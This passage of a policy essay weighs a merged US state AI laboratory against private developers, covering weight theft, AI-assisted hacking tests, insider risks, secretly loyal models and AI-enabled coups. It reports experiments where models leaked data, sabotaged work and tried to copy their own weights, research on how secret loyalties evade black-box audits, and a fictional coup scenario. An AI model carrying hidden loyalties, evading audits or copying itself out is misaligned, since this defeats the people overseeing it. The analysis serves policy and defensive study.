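| International halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
| Private development, light regulation | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

Barnett and Scher rate a national project as less prone to misuse than private development, more likely to lead to war or a lasting bad regime, and equally likely to lead to loss of control. Both researchers favour a halt, and they assume that the national project would race. A project ordered to go slowly would deserve different ratings.

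Games and scenarios cannot show how likely a war is. If the rules give the leader a decisive advantage, players who attack the leader are responding to the rules. Players also know that a mistake will not kill anyone. Games are better at exposing decisions that nobody has prepared for. A government considering a merger could have its own officials play the Chinese side and see when they wanted to act and what information would have stopped them.

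### How Beijing would probably read it

In September 2026, Chinese officials responded to a milder proposal than an American merger, which they have not yet had to respond to. Dario Amodei had proposed a slowdown that included continued limits on chip sales to keep China behind. Foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun condemned "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition", ABC News reported. The state-run *Global Times* called Amodei's essay a "Cold War playbook". In a separate dispute over whether Chinese companies had copied abilities from American models, the commerce ministry accused the United States of pursuing a "monopoly of the AI industry".

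People outside the government went further. Xin Qiang of Fudan University said that AI governance should not become a tool to lock in existing advantages (Chen, *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*, 2026). Victor Gao, vice-president of a Chinese think tank, said that China "will never allow" any country to dominate AI (ChinaTechNews, *AI becomes the new arms race*, 2026). Gao does not speak for the government, and a newspaper editorial is not government policy. But if these people saw a proposal to slow down as containment, a laboratory that Washington named after the Manhattan Project and told to win would look worse to them.

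Beijing has also been willing to talk. After Trump and Xi Jinping met in late September, the foreign ministry said the two leaders had held "in-depth discussions" on AI, according to ChinaTechNews' *Beijing Respects U.S. Move to Rebrand Artificial Intelligence as 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Policy Analyst Attacks America's New 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) reported that the two governments had agreed to set up a formal dialogue, with the next session due in November. If the American government wanted a merger for safety, it could use that dialogue to explain its plans before announcing them, but this would be difficult while it also restricted chips. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute asked what cooperation on safety would look like if the United States also limited China's access to the most advanced computing power.

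The size of China's response depends on how much faster it could go. If its laboratories are already using every good chip they can get, an alarmed government could do little at first beyond moving chips from other uses to the strongest laboratory. The 10% in the example might then be too high. If Chinese officials have been holding back for the sake of safety or the economy, 20% might be too low. American analysts would need to look for changes such as these:

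- Leading Chinese researchers stop publishing or disappear from public view.
- Chinese companies stop giving away the weights of their best models, which Gao presented as China's answer to American dominance.
- The state moves chips from several laboratories to one, or builds data centres with their own power supply and no obvious customers.
- Chip smuggling increases, or China limits exports of the minerals that foreign chip factories need.
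- Intruders in American data centres and power companies begin to prepare for sabotage and not only to copy files.
- Chinese officials cancel sessions of the AI dialogue or send junior staff.

Most of these signs have innocent explanations. A company may stop giving away its models because it wants to charge for them, and Chinese data centres were growing anyway. Several changes within a few weeks of an American announcement would be harder to explain in these ways. Preparations for sabotage would be the most urgent sign, because they could mean that Beijing had stopped trying to catch up and decided to block the laboratory instead.

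## Whether it would keep dangerous capabilities from being stolen or misused

If China could not keep up with an American laboratory, it might try to steal the laboratory's model. Supporters of a merger worry most about theft, but people can also misuse a frontier model without stealing it. Customers may use it to commit crimes, employees may abuse their access, and officials may use it unlawfully or recklessly on the state's behalf. A single laboratory would affect each of these dangers differently.

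### How well companies guard their weights

Someone who steals a model's weights can run it without safeguards, and the developer can neither watch him nor cut him off. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, RAND (2024) proposed the scale that people in the field now use to discuss this risk. Each of its five security levels should stop a stronger class of attacker:

| Level | Strongest attack it should stop |
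|---|---|
| 1 | Amateur attempts |
| 2 | Opportunistic attacks by professional hackers |
| 3 | Crime syndicates and insiders |
| 4 | Routine operations by the most capable states |
| 5 | Those states' top-priority operations |

RAND interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 ways to steal model weights, from exploiting out-of-date software to bribery and armed break-ins. It judged that states could carry out eight of these but criminals and insiders could not, so a company that stops at level 3 may have no defence against those eight. The experts mostly agreed about what criminals can do but much less about states. This makes the top of the scale, which matters most to the case for a state laboratory, the least certain part.

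*Closing the AI Security Gap* puts the frontier companies at roughly level 3 in 2026. It also describes a reported breach at Anthropic in April, in which unauthorised people used a contractor's access to reach Claude Mythos Preview on the day of its limited release. Using a model is less serious than copying its weights, because the company can lock the intruders out. But a company that fails to keep out intruders like these is unlikely to keep out a foreign intelligence service.

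Level 3 may also protect less than it did in 2024. RAND's scale ranks attackers by their money, staff and skill combined, but AI can now supply some of the skill. Google has warned that AI is giving attackers with modest resources the reach of a state (Townsend, *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns*, 2026).

A government can offer secure buildings, background checks and warnings from its intelligence services. These would help, but several American intelligence agencies are among RAND's examples of organisations that suffered severe breaches despite investing heavily in security.

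### One target or four

A single laboratory would have fewer security systems that could fail and perhaps fewer models to protect, as Forethought's researchers point out. It would also have more money for security than any one company. But it would attract more serious attacks, which might begin before its defences were ready.

A larger staff also gives a foreign agency more people to bribe or threaten. Aschenbrenner's core team of a few hundred researchers would be easier to vet than the staff of today's companies. But a crash programme with trillions of dollars might hire more people than all the companies employ now.

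In an invented example, four companies each face an independent 10% chance that someone steals their weights over some period, so the chance of at least one theft is 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%. Merging them into a single laboratory reduces the risk only if the laboratory's own chance of theft is below that. If its chance were 30%, three times that of any one company, the merger would still reduce the risk.

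That margin shrinks if the chances are linked, as they probably are, because the companies share many suppliers and much of their software. If one flaw could expose all four, the chance of at least one theft is lower, and so is the limit that a single laboratory has to beat:

| Four companies (invented figures) | Chance of at least one theft |
|---|---|
| 10% each, independent | 34% |
| 10% each, of which 5% comes from a flaw that exposes all four | 23% |
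| 10% each, all of it from a flaw that exposes all four | 10% |
| 5% each after government help, independent | 19% |
| 2.6% each after government help, independent | 10% |

The calculation also counts every theft as equally bad. A terrorist group might settle for the fourth-best American model, so for that danger the right measure is the chance of *any* theft. The Chinese government already has good models of its own and would want the best American one. A merger reduces that danger only if the laboratory's chance of theft, even under heavier attack, is below the leading company's 10%. Forethought's researchers reach a similar conclusion by a different argument. They think a merger is more likely to keep the weights from weaker thieves than from China, which is highly skilled and would have more reason to try.

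The last two rows show the alternative, in which the government helps every company improve its security. It could set requirements, pay part of the cost and lend staff. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* is a first attempt at rules for level 5, and it calls for standards that let researchers stay productive. The companies probably will not reach level 5 alone. Nevo argues in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that market forces are not enough. A company loses sales if someone steals its model, but other people suffer most of the harm the thief does with it, so the company has too little reason to pay for protection.

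A merger would have an advantage if skilled defenders are scarce. Few people know how to protect a data centre from a determined state, and dividing them among four companies might leave all four short of level 5.

Methods for improving models are worth stealing, as well as the weights. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) deals with these methods, which are spread across code, documents and people's memories. A researcher can give some of them away in a brief conversation. A spy at one company now learns mainly that company's methods, but could learn every company's in a merged laboratory. The director could divide the staff into compartments, as Groves did with the sites of the atomic bomb project, but the laboratory would then lose much of the benefit of pooling its knowledge.

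The merger itself would also be a dangerous time, because several companies moving their models to new systems would be likely to create extra, less secure copies of sensitive data. Such copies are one of the 38 routes on RAND's list.

### What customers can do with a frontier model

Protecting the weights does not stop paying customers from misusing the model. The best recent evidence on what they could do with it concerns hacking. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network, built by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models. AISI then built a much harder simulation, Zero Energy, with strong defences and no way in left on purpose. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), these two OpenAI models broke into the network in every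 completed run, without human help. OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

Constantin reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs of the test, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it finished, but took nearly three times as long. AISI had expected the test to last much longer.

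The test was easier than a real attack in some ways, because nobody was defending the network and a setup error gave the models more access than AISI had intended. In September the security company Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra could exploit serious flaws in a range of targets, but Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports no success against fully hardened ones. AISI still thinks its own results support OpenAI's "Critical" rating for both models. OpenAI gives that rating to a model that can, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help.

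AISI also switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, so its results are a better guide to what a thief, an employee or a government could do than to what an ordinary customer could. In OpenAI's own tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests that tried to get round its limits on hacking, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, eight attempts would give about an even chance of getting past Astra's limits at least once. But OpenAI watches for suspicious behaviour and sets stricter limits for accounts it considers risky.

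Companies do catch many of these customers. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts it had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026). About two-thirds had used AI to make attack tools such as malware. Customers can also be foreign governments. In November 2025 Anthropic announced that it had disrupted a campaign by a Chinese state-sponsored group against about 30 organisations worldwide. Claude did 80% to 90% of the work, according to the law firm Paul Weiss.

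A single laboratory would make it harder for a banned customer to start again with another developer, and no competitor could win customers by being less strict. But a state laboratory that sold its best model to the whole economy would still have to tell honest customers from criminals. Most of the benefit would come from restricting who can use the model, which a government can also require of private companies, as it briefly did with Claude Fable 5.

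Anthropic voluntarily restricted Mythos Preview to selected organisations so that they could find and fix flaws in their software before attackers found them. But another company can release a similar model at any time. A single state-run laboratory, or one rule for every company, would remove that problem within the country.

### Attackers who use free models

No American laboratory could control the models that many attackers use now. On November 24, 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. According to Johnson's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026), the attackers combined automated hacking software with cheap open models, whose weights anyone can download, or with models accessed through illegal resellers. An analyst at the security company CrowdStrike said that even DeepSeek,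 a Chinese open model, could be a powerful weapon in the right hands. In an attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina, the hacker gave an AI agent very simple instructions, and it found a way in after 90 minutes.

A national laboratory could end the illegal resale of its own models if it vetted every customer. But it would control only the capabilities that open models lack, and only until those models catch up. If an open model matched GPT-6.2 Astra nine months after Astra's release, even the strictest control of Astra would have restricted those capabilities for nine months at most. Computer Weekly's *AI-powered cyber attacks may be just months away, warn Five Eyes* (2026) reports that American, British and allied cyber agencies are concerned that hostile states may quickly catch up with American AI.

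The value of those months depends on how many flaws people fix in the meantime. The attacks the NCSC has seen so far exploit old, known weaknesses, and ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly all of them. Current tools are also easy to detect because they generate so much network activity, although the agency warns that future tools may be stealthier (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). A government mainly worried about current attacks would do better to pay for hospital software updates than to merge its AI companies.

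### What defenders would lose

Limits on access also keep a model from people who would use it for defence. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that Dave Chismon of the NCSC argued in September that defenders could not yet use AI as freely as attackers. A criminal loses little if an AI agent crashes the system it is attacking, but a hospital cannot take that risk with its own computers. Software makers issued patches at record rates over the summer, but patches can also cause harm. Johnson mentions outages in the United States that seem to result partly from widespread patching.

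A selective release like that of Mythos Preview works well when a few companies maintain software that millions of people use. It does much less for a water company whose control system came from a supplier that no longer exists. To protect companies like that, a developer has to give the model to thousands of small organisations, and criminals will get access to some of their accounts.

Private developers have a commercial reason to widen access, which helps small defenders and sometimes attackers. A state laboratory would have a reason to keep access narrow, because officials would take the blame for an attack made with their model but rarely for one the model could have prevented. An organisation refused access could not go to another American developer, and might have to defend itself with the same open models that attackers use.

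One compromise is to give every new model to defenders first and to the public some months later. A single laboratory could do this easily. Several companies could do it too if a regulator set the same waiting period for all of them.

### Employees and AI agents on the inside

Most of RAND's experts regarded insiders as a major source of risk. A state laboratory could vet its staff more thoroughly than a company can, and keep checking them after hiring them. But the government's record is mixed. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) describes several people who had access to highly classified information. Robert Hanssen, a senior FBI official, passed counterintelligence secrets to Moscow and went undetected for about two decades. Harold Martin, a contractor, kept classified files at his home and in his car.

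An employee can misuse a model without stealing it. AISI's results suggest that an employee who can run a version without safeguards could attack a well-defended network for a few hundred dollars. The risk depends more on how many people have this access than on how many laboratories there are. A merger would reduce the risk if it gave fewer people access and required a second person to approve each use, but the government could impose the same rules on private developers.

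AI systems can also be insider threats. In experiments, models have leaked information, sabotaged work and tried to copy their own weights to another computer. Pistillo and colleagues caution that a model that does these things in an artificial test would not necessarily do them in normal use. But they point out that most American rules on insider threats refer to people, so existing monitoring may miss an AI agent that has the same access as a cleared employee. They recommend testing a model realistically before an agency gives it access, and monitoring it constantly afterwards.

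Having several developers is an advantage here because a government can use one company's model to monitor another's. If a single laboratory built every frontier model in the country, the monitoring model and the model being monitored might share the same fault.

### Who could refuse the state

The state is also the user best placed to do harm with a powerful model. Mishcon de Reya expects the most advanced AI hacking to remain with capable states, which have the money, data and expertise to adapt models for it. Officials misuse such models when they break the law, turn them on their own citizens, or leave the public exposed to protect a secret weapon. Spying on a foreign government is not in itself misuse.

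Officials face that last temptation whenever an intelligence agency finds a flaw in common software. The agency can tell the manufacturer, who will repair it, or keep quiet and use the flaw against foreign targets. The American government has procedures for making this choice, but they have not always worked well. In 2017 a hacking tool that had leaked from the National Security Agency (NSA) helped to spread WannaCry, malicious software that disrupted British hospitals. A state laboratory with models like Mythos or Astra could find many flaws. Its most important users would include the armed forces and intelligence agencies, which would want to keep some of the flaws secret.

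Surveillance raises a similar problem. Intelligence agencies collect far more messages and records than their staff can read, and the work of reading them has limited surveillance even where the law did not. A model that reads everything removes most of that work. The state can buy such a model from a company, so a merger would not create this danger, but it would leave fewer people in a position to object.

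A private developer can refuse the state, as Anthropic did in its dispute with the Pentagon, but few companies seem willing to do so. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) notes that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all once banned military uses and gradually reversed course between 2024 and 2026. Officials can also turn to a competitor, so a company's refusal is unlikely to keep AI from the state for long. Its main value is that it makes the dispute public and can bring it before a court.

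In a state laboratory, the same demand would be an instruction from a superior, and it might be classified. A researcher could object or resign, but the public might never hear why. In 2013 Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, took secret documents and gave them to journalists, who revealed that the agency was collecting Americans' telephone records in bulk. Two years later a federal appeals court ruled that Congress had never authorised the programme. Pistillo and colleagues list Snowden among their examples of insider risk. Controls strong enough to stop a spy from carrying files out of the laboratory would also stop an employee from taking them to journalists, as Snowden did.

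## How it would change the risk of a coup

A coup, in which a small group illegitimately seizes control of the state, is a narrower risk than officials misusing a model. So far, every group that has staged a coup has needed many other people to obey it or stand aside. Very capable AI could do much of what those people do. The effect of a single state-run laboratory on the risk of a coup therefore depends on who would command its models and who could stop that person.

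### Why plotters need other people

Most counts of coups use a dataset that the political scientists Powell and Thyne introduced in *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* (2011). It covers illegal, open attempts by soldiers or other members of the state elite to remove the sitting government. An attempt counts as a success if the plotters hold power for at least seven days. They found 457 attempts, of which 227 succeeded. *Leadership Transitions and Survival* puts the number of successes at 245 by 2024. Powell and Thyne added an attempt in Niger in August 2026. Attempts have become rarer since the Cold War, and very few occur in established democracies.

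About half of coup attempts succeed, but any given plot may have better or worse odds. Capozza argues in *When Coups Win* that plotters wait until their chances justify the risk of being hanged, so the success rate mostly reflects how much risk they will accept. The rate is highest for the plotters with the least firepower, which suggests that weapons do not decide the outcome.

In *Seizing Power*, Singh draws on 300 hours of interviews with coup participants and on 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000. He argues that soldiers want to avoid fighting one another and to end up on the winning side, so each does what he expects the others to do. Game theorists call this a coordination game. Plotters therefore try to make their victory look certain before it is real, by taking over the radio station, announcing that the army is with them, and letting everyone notice that nobody objects. Plotters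 of higher rank succeed more often, according to a review of the book in Australian Outlook.

In an August 2025 podcast interview, AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson suggests that a tenth of an army could be enough to win this way. The other soldiers might prefer the old government, but they would not know how many of their comrades felt the same.

The bluff can also fail. In August 1991 the Soviet defence minister and the head of the KGB, the secret police, tried to take power from Mikhail Gorbachev. They formally commanded nearly all the armed force in the country, but some officers refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days.

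Plotters who seize power still need other people's cooperation to govern. Davidson mentions a military government in Ghana that gave up power because so much of society disliked how it ran the country. A ruler whose AI systems could keep the economy and the ministries working would not need that cooperation.

### Leaders who remove the limits on their own office

Powell and Thyne count only attempts to remove the sitting government, so they leave out leaders who extend their own power. In what political scientists call an executive coup, an elected leader fills the courts and the legislature with loyalists and changes the law in his favour, until nobody can stop him. Davidson's main example is Venezuela, which was a fairly healthy democracy for decades but was considered authoritarian by most observers by 2020. Such a coup often doesn't happen on a single day, so it is hard to count and hard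 to resist.

This is the more relevant danger for a state-run laboratory, because the head of government would already be in charge of it. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026), a study of how AI could undermine civilian control of armed force, judges that such consolidation is probably more plausible than a coup in the narrow sense. The 457 attempts in the dataset are little help in estimating how likely such consolidation is.

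### AI workers that obey one leader

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes three ways AI could help a small group seize power. All three assume AI systems that surpass the best human experts in fields such as weapons design, strategy and hacking. AI seems to be reaching that level first in hacking, judging by the British tests of OpenAI's latest models, but no army has yet replaced its soldiers with machines.

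The first way AI could make a coup easier is by giving one person a workforce that obeys them. A president who orders troops to arrest legislators risks their refusal, but a robot or software agent will refuse only if someone has trained it to. Developers train a model to follow a document called a model specification, which sets out how the model should behave and whose instructions it should put first. If the specification doesn't say what to do when the leader's orders conflict with the law, the model may follow an illegal order.

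With one state-run laboratory, officials who answer to the president would write that document for every frontier model in the country. The president could argue that military systems should simply obey the commander-in-chief, as drones do now. Davidson thinks this would violate the spirit of the American constitution, but he isn't confident that the text rules it out. The armed forces and ministries, which would have no other domestic supplier, would then replace some of their staff with these models. If the president later gave an unlawful order, the people who might have refused it would no longer have those jobs.

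If several companies supply the government, each writes its own specification, and its contract with the government sets the terms of use. Officials cannot change such a contract alone, and a company can refuse to sign, as Anthropic did. But Davidson concedes that companies would bargain from a weak position. In a constitutional crisis, a president also might need only 10% of military systems to obey him if the other 90% did nothing. Having several suppliers therefore protects a country only if some of their systems, or soldiers, would actively resist.

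A war or the threat of one would make a coup easier, because commanders who feared defeat would accept poorly tested systems. A government laboratory founded to beat China would be under that pressure from its first day.

### Loyalties that nobody has disclosed

A president can openly demand obedient systems and claim a legal right to them, while others would have to work in secret. A model has a secret loyalty if someone has deliberately made it serve a particular person or group without telling its users or overseers. Forethought thinks the head of an AI project is most likely to do this, though an official, a senior employee or a foreign government could too.

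In one of Forethought's fictional scenarios, state ownership of frontier AI does not prevent a coup plot, because the plotter is the laboratory's government-appointed director. The US government centralises frontier AI in "Project Prometheus" in 2030 and appoints Nathan Reeves to run it. He gradually replaces his researchers with AI systems that answer only to him, and has them make all later models secretly loyal to him. The models pass their security tests because nobody outside the project understands them well enough, and the armed forces use them in drones, tanks and communications. When the president tries to escalate a foreign conflict, Reeves sends robots to surround the White House.

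A merger would make such a plot easier to carry out in three respects:

- **Auditing.** The laboratory would know far more than anyone else about how to create and detect secret loyalties. Outside auditors would lack the skill to check its models, and the laboratory's own audits would rely on AI systems that might have the same loyalty.
- **Cross-checking.** The government could no longer use one developer's models to monitor another's. That check suits secret loyalties well, because a loyalty exists only where somebody has put it, as *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* points out. One in Claude would probably be missing from Gemini and GPT.
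- **Dependence.** If every agency ran models from one source, one hidden loyalty could affect all of them at once.

Private competition might not preserve these checks. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* (May 2026) predicts that one company will more likely than not pull far ahead of the others, which would leave no equal to check its models. A merger would make that outcome certain and immediate.

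### What auditors have found so far

Researchers have begun to test whether anyone would notice a secret loyalty in an AI model. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained small open models to favour one politician in narrow circumstances and behave normally otherwise. Auditors could talk to the models but couldn't look inside them or see their training data. Lamerton and Roger varied how much the auditors knew in advance.

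Auditors who did not know the politician's name found nothing with any of five standard methods, even when they knew what triggered the behaviour. Those who knew the name detected the loyalty in at most 17% of tries with any one method, and often in none. An automated auditing tool that was not given the name did no better.

Checking the training data worked better. Lamerton and Roger had another AI model rate samples of the data, and in one test five of the seven samples it rated most worrying were ones they had planted. When planted samples were rarer, only one of the top three was planted, but one would be enough to start an investigation. They warn that a more sophisticated attacker might get past this check too.

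In *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, Kwon and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers have neglected secret loyalties and that technical defences are needed, because rules and public pressure work only on loyalties that people know about. Their summary, *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, finds gaps in every kind of defence they examined, from data checks to monitoring a model in use. They advise governments to buy AI from several suppliers and to get their testing tools from someone other than the model's maker. A country with one frontier laboratory could follow that advice only by buying abroad or using weaker models.

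Kwon and colleagues also describe how Grok 4, a commercial model from Elon Musk's company xAI, was found in July 2025 to look up Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. The company called this unintended, and there is no proof that anyone planned it. The public could notice the behavior because they could use Grok, but a classified model has no public users.

None of this shows that a deployed model has a secret loyalty, or that one could run a coup. Lamerton and Roger's largest model was far smaller than a frontier model, and its loyalty appeared in about 70% of suitable test conversations but much less reliably elsewhere. The model also only encouraged users to take extreme action, which falls far short of secretly pursuing a plan for years. *AI Integrity* (2026) concluded in June that models did not yet have the awareness and independence to scheme for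 a hidden master, but might soon.

The experiments do show that questioning a model is a poor way to find out whom it serves. Auditors need the training data and access to the model's internal workings, which a state laboratory could withhold as secret. If the laboratory only let auditors question the model, a good result should not reassure anyone.

### Models that only a few people can use

The third way is for a few people to keep the best models for themselves. This may begin with a sensible decision to restrict a model that is very good at hacking or weapons design. A private company would still want to sell a limited version, but a state laboratory would have little need for customers and could keep the model secret for much longer.

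Fewer people inside the laboratory could then have access to the strongest models, too. Many researchers now need those models for their work. If AI takes over most of that work, the director and a few senior officials might be the only people who still use them. They could exempt themselves from monitoring on grounds of national security. Members of Congress, judges and journalists would have to oversee the laboratory with weaker models than its own, and might not know how much weaker.

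Forethought describes several uses for such an advantage. A head of government could ask the models which legal loopholes would let him weaken the courts, or have them plan election campaigns that his opponents could not match. In one scenario, the legislature opposes a president's plans, and he uses hacking tools that only he has to disable some of the army's robots and take over the rest. In others, the plotters use automated factories to build weapons. Doing this today would take so many workers that one of them would reveal the plot.

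Open models would limit this advantage as long as being a few months behind makes only a modest difference. If AI greatly sped up its own development, that lag could leave the opposition hopelessly outmatched.

The three ways also reinforce one another. AI systems that do research and openly obey the director could create later models that secretly obey him. A secretly loyal model could do its best work for one person and deliberately do worse for everyone else, so only that person would have access to its full abilities, even if the whole government used it.

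### Why company heads may be no safer

All of this counts against a single laboratory only if the alternative is safer. Company heads would have exclusive access to their own models by default, and Davidson sees few effective limits on them. Although he co-wrote the main warning about central projects, he thinks the present arrangement is so poor that a very carefully designed central project could *reduce* the risk of a coup. He thinks several regulated companies would reduce it further.

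If several companies develop frontier AI, there are also several people who might attempt a coup. A founder with enough voting shares may answer to nobody, which strengthens Aschenbrenner's case for relying on the courts and Congress. But an executive coup begins by weakening those institutions, and the person who leads it has usually won an election.

A company head would find it harder to stage a coup than a president would. His models would need secret loyalties that stayed hidden for years, and a new testing method could expose an old model at any time. Armies use varied equipment from many contractors, so his models would also have to influence the design of systems that other people inspect. A president could do most of what he needed in public and claim legal authority for each step.

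Few companies have seized power. American fruit companies helped to overthrow governments in Central America, but those were rich companies in poor countries. Davidson knows of no arms manufacturer that has used its own weapons for a coup. Such a company would need soldiers and would have to contend with the army's other suppliers. AI could let any developer do without soldiers, and merging the developers into a single laboratory would leave it with no rival suppliers.

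One deterrent may apply to everybody. Daniel Filan, who interviewed Davidson, suggested that anyone able to make an AI secretly loyal to himself should worry that it was only pretending to be loyal and had aims of its own. Davidson was not convinced, because he expects people to be able to build in loyalties well before AI can deceive its makers unaided, and he thinks companies will deploy their models widely despite such doubts. But he agreed that a plotter who took the danger seriously might hesitate to give his models control of an army.

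Having several companies also doesn't protect against a coup if one group can control them all. Governments that fear coups often divide their armed forces so that one part can resist another. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* accepts the comparison with AI, but adds that the division helps only if no single coalition can block every way of recovering control. Four developers might not be independent in practice if they all ran their models in the same company's data centres, under contracts that one official could cancel.

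### An illustration

Invented numbers can show what the disagreement is about. Suppose each laboratory has a 2% chance, over some period, of being used to attempt a coup. With one laboratory, an attempt has a 50% chance of success, so the chance of a successful coup is 0.02 × 0.5, or 1%. With four, the other three could expose or resist the plotter, so each attempt has only a 5% chance of success. Each laboratory then adds 0.1%, for a total of about 0.4%.

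With four laboratories, the chance of at least one coup attempt is 1 − 0.98⁴, or about 7.8%, compared with 2% for a single laboratory. Four are still safer because so few attempts succeed. The risk of a successful coup would be equal if an attempt with four laboratories had about a 12.5% chance of success. Four laboratories are therefore safer only if rivals cut a plotter's chance of success to less than a quarter of what it would be with a single laboratory.

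| Laboratories | Chance of an attempt at each | Chance that an attempt succeeds | Chance of a successful coup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 50% | 1% |
| 4 | 2% | 5% | 0.4% |
| 4 | 2% | 12.5% | 1% |
| 4 | 2% | 25% | 2% |
| 1, with strong safeguards | 2% | 10% | 0.2% |
| 1, with better odds attracting plotters | 4% | 50% | 2% |
| 4, with worse odds deterring them | 0.5% | 5% | 0.1% |

The last two rows allow the number of attempts to change. If Capozza is right that plotters wait for good odds, a laboratory that offered a 50% chance of success would tempt more people than one that offered 5%. With these figures, the single laboratory is 20 times as dangerous. Safeguards could reverse the ranking, as the fifth row shows, but only if a leader who wanted to remove them could not.

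The four laboratories' attempts would not be independent either. The head of one company might attempt a coup because he feared that a rival was about to, which could raise the total risk. Or a single crisis might tempt all four at once. If they always tried together, the total risk would be 2% × (1 − 0.95⁴), or 0.37%, almost the same as before.

The president complicates the comparison more, because he could attempt a coup in either case. Suppose the single laboratory's 2% chance of an attempt already includes him. With four companies, his risk must be added separately, say another 2% chance of an attempt and a one-in-five chance of success if he pressures all four. That adds 0.4% and brings the total for four companies to 0.8%, close to the single laboratory's 1%. The case for several companies therefore depends heavily on whether they would resist a president, as well as on whether they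 would watch one another.

### What the published estimates rest on

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts in late 2025 about 24 risks from AI. The experts answered in three rounds and could revise their answers after reading one another's reasons. On average, they gave an 18% chance (95% confidence interval 12.1% to 24.8%) that AI would cause catastrophic harm by centralising power before the end of 2030 if nobody took new precautions. With practical precautions, the figure was still above 10%.

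That is not an estimate of the risk of a coup. Power can become centralised without one, and catastrophic harm could mean outcomes as different as a million deaths, a loss of $100 billion and the worldwide collapse of democracy. Saeri and colleagues describe the figures as a summary of what experts believe, not as real-world frequencies.

Davidson put the chance of a coup in the United States at about 10%, without setting a date, and called the figure "very made up". He reasoned that a small number of developers and a powerful government were likely anyway. It was less certain that somebody would decide on something as drastic as a coup and that the plan would work. Giving each of these two steps a 40% chance makes 16%, and he said the total should perhaps be higher because a company head and a president could each try.

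Davidson considers the risk greater in China and Russia, where the leader has already removed most of the limits on his power. A single Chinese laboratory would therefore have less effect on who rules the country. But it could free the leader from the officials and soldiers he still relies on, which would make his rule much harder to end.

Neither estimate compares one laboratory with several. Changes that outsiders could observe are more useful than either percentage for judging a real proposal. Each sign in this table also has a harmless explanation, which a leader seeking more power would be sure to offer. The signs are most worrying in combination, such as when officials stop keeping records of their own use of the AI in the same months that outside auditors lose access.

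| Warning sign | Why it matters | Harmless explanation |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems that report only to the director replace the laboratory's researchers | Fewer people could notice a plot or refuse to help | AI does the work faster |
| Military models must put the president's orders first, with little check on whether they are legal | Nobody would refuse an unlawful order | Commanders need weapons that respond reliably |
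| Senior officials use models without safeguards and keep no records | Investigators could not find out what they asked for | The work is highly secret |
| Outside auditors lose access to training data or to the models' internal workings | A secret loyalty would be harder to find | Every extra person with access is a security risk |
| The armed forces stop buying AI from anyone else | No independent system could check the laboratory's models | One supplier is simpler and cheaper |
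| Only the president's party in Congress learns what the newest models can do | The opposition could not judge the danger or respond | Leaders want to prevent leaks |
| The government uses emergency powers to put untested systems into service | Flaws in the chain of command would go unnoticed | The emergency is real |

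## How citizens could lose influence without a coup

A government can stop responding to its citizens without anyone seizing power. Elections and courts continue, but officials can ignore the public with few consequences. A single state laboratory could make this more likely, because its AI might supply the money, labor and military force that the state now has to get from its people.

### What governments need from their people

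Between elections, governments still depend on their citizens every day. People pay taxes, work, serve in the army and the police, and obey most laws without anyone forcing them. A government that loses this cooperation has trouble governing. In January 2019, a few unpaid air traffic controllers stayed home, flights into New York's LaGuardia airport stopped for a time, and a 35-day US government shutdown ended the same day.

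Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (*Gradual Disempowerment*, 2025) distinguish the control people exercise on purpose, such as voting, from the influence they have because the state needs them. They suspect that being needed matters more, though people rarely notice it because it has been true in every society. Even a dictator needs people to staff the secret police, and states built schools and widened political rights partly because they wanted skilled workers and willing soldiers.

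AI could weaken each of these ties. Taxes on people's incomes and wages supply about four-fifths of American federal revenue, but if AI did most of the work, the money would have to come from whoever owned the AI. Strikes would also do less damage. Machines would replace some of the soldiers and officials who might refuse an order, and AI surveillance would make it easier to force people to obey.

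Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine make a similar argument about incentives in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025). In their view, powerful organisations look after ordinary people because people bring in money and can threaten those organisations' hold on power. If AI brings in the money instead, the state gets no return from educating anyone. Parents might still want human teachers for their children, but the government would have less reason to pay for schools.

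Neither account depends on a plot or a state laboratory. Private companies would replace workers to cut costs, and Kulveit and colleagues expect governments to automate too, because a state that relied on people would fall behind its rivals. Much of the danger therefore exists whoever owns the AI, and only the last column of this table counts against a merger:

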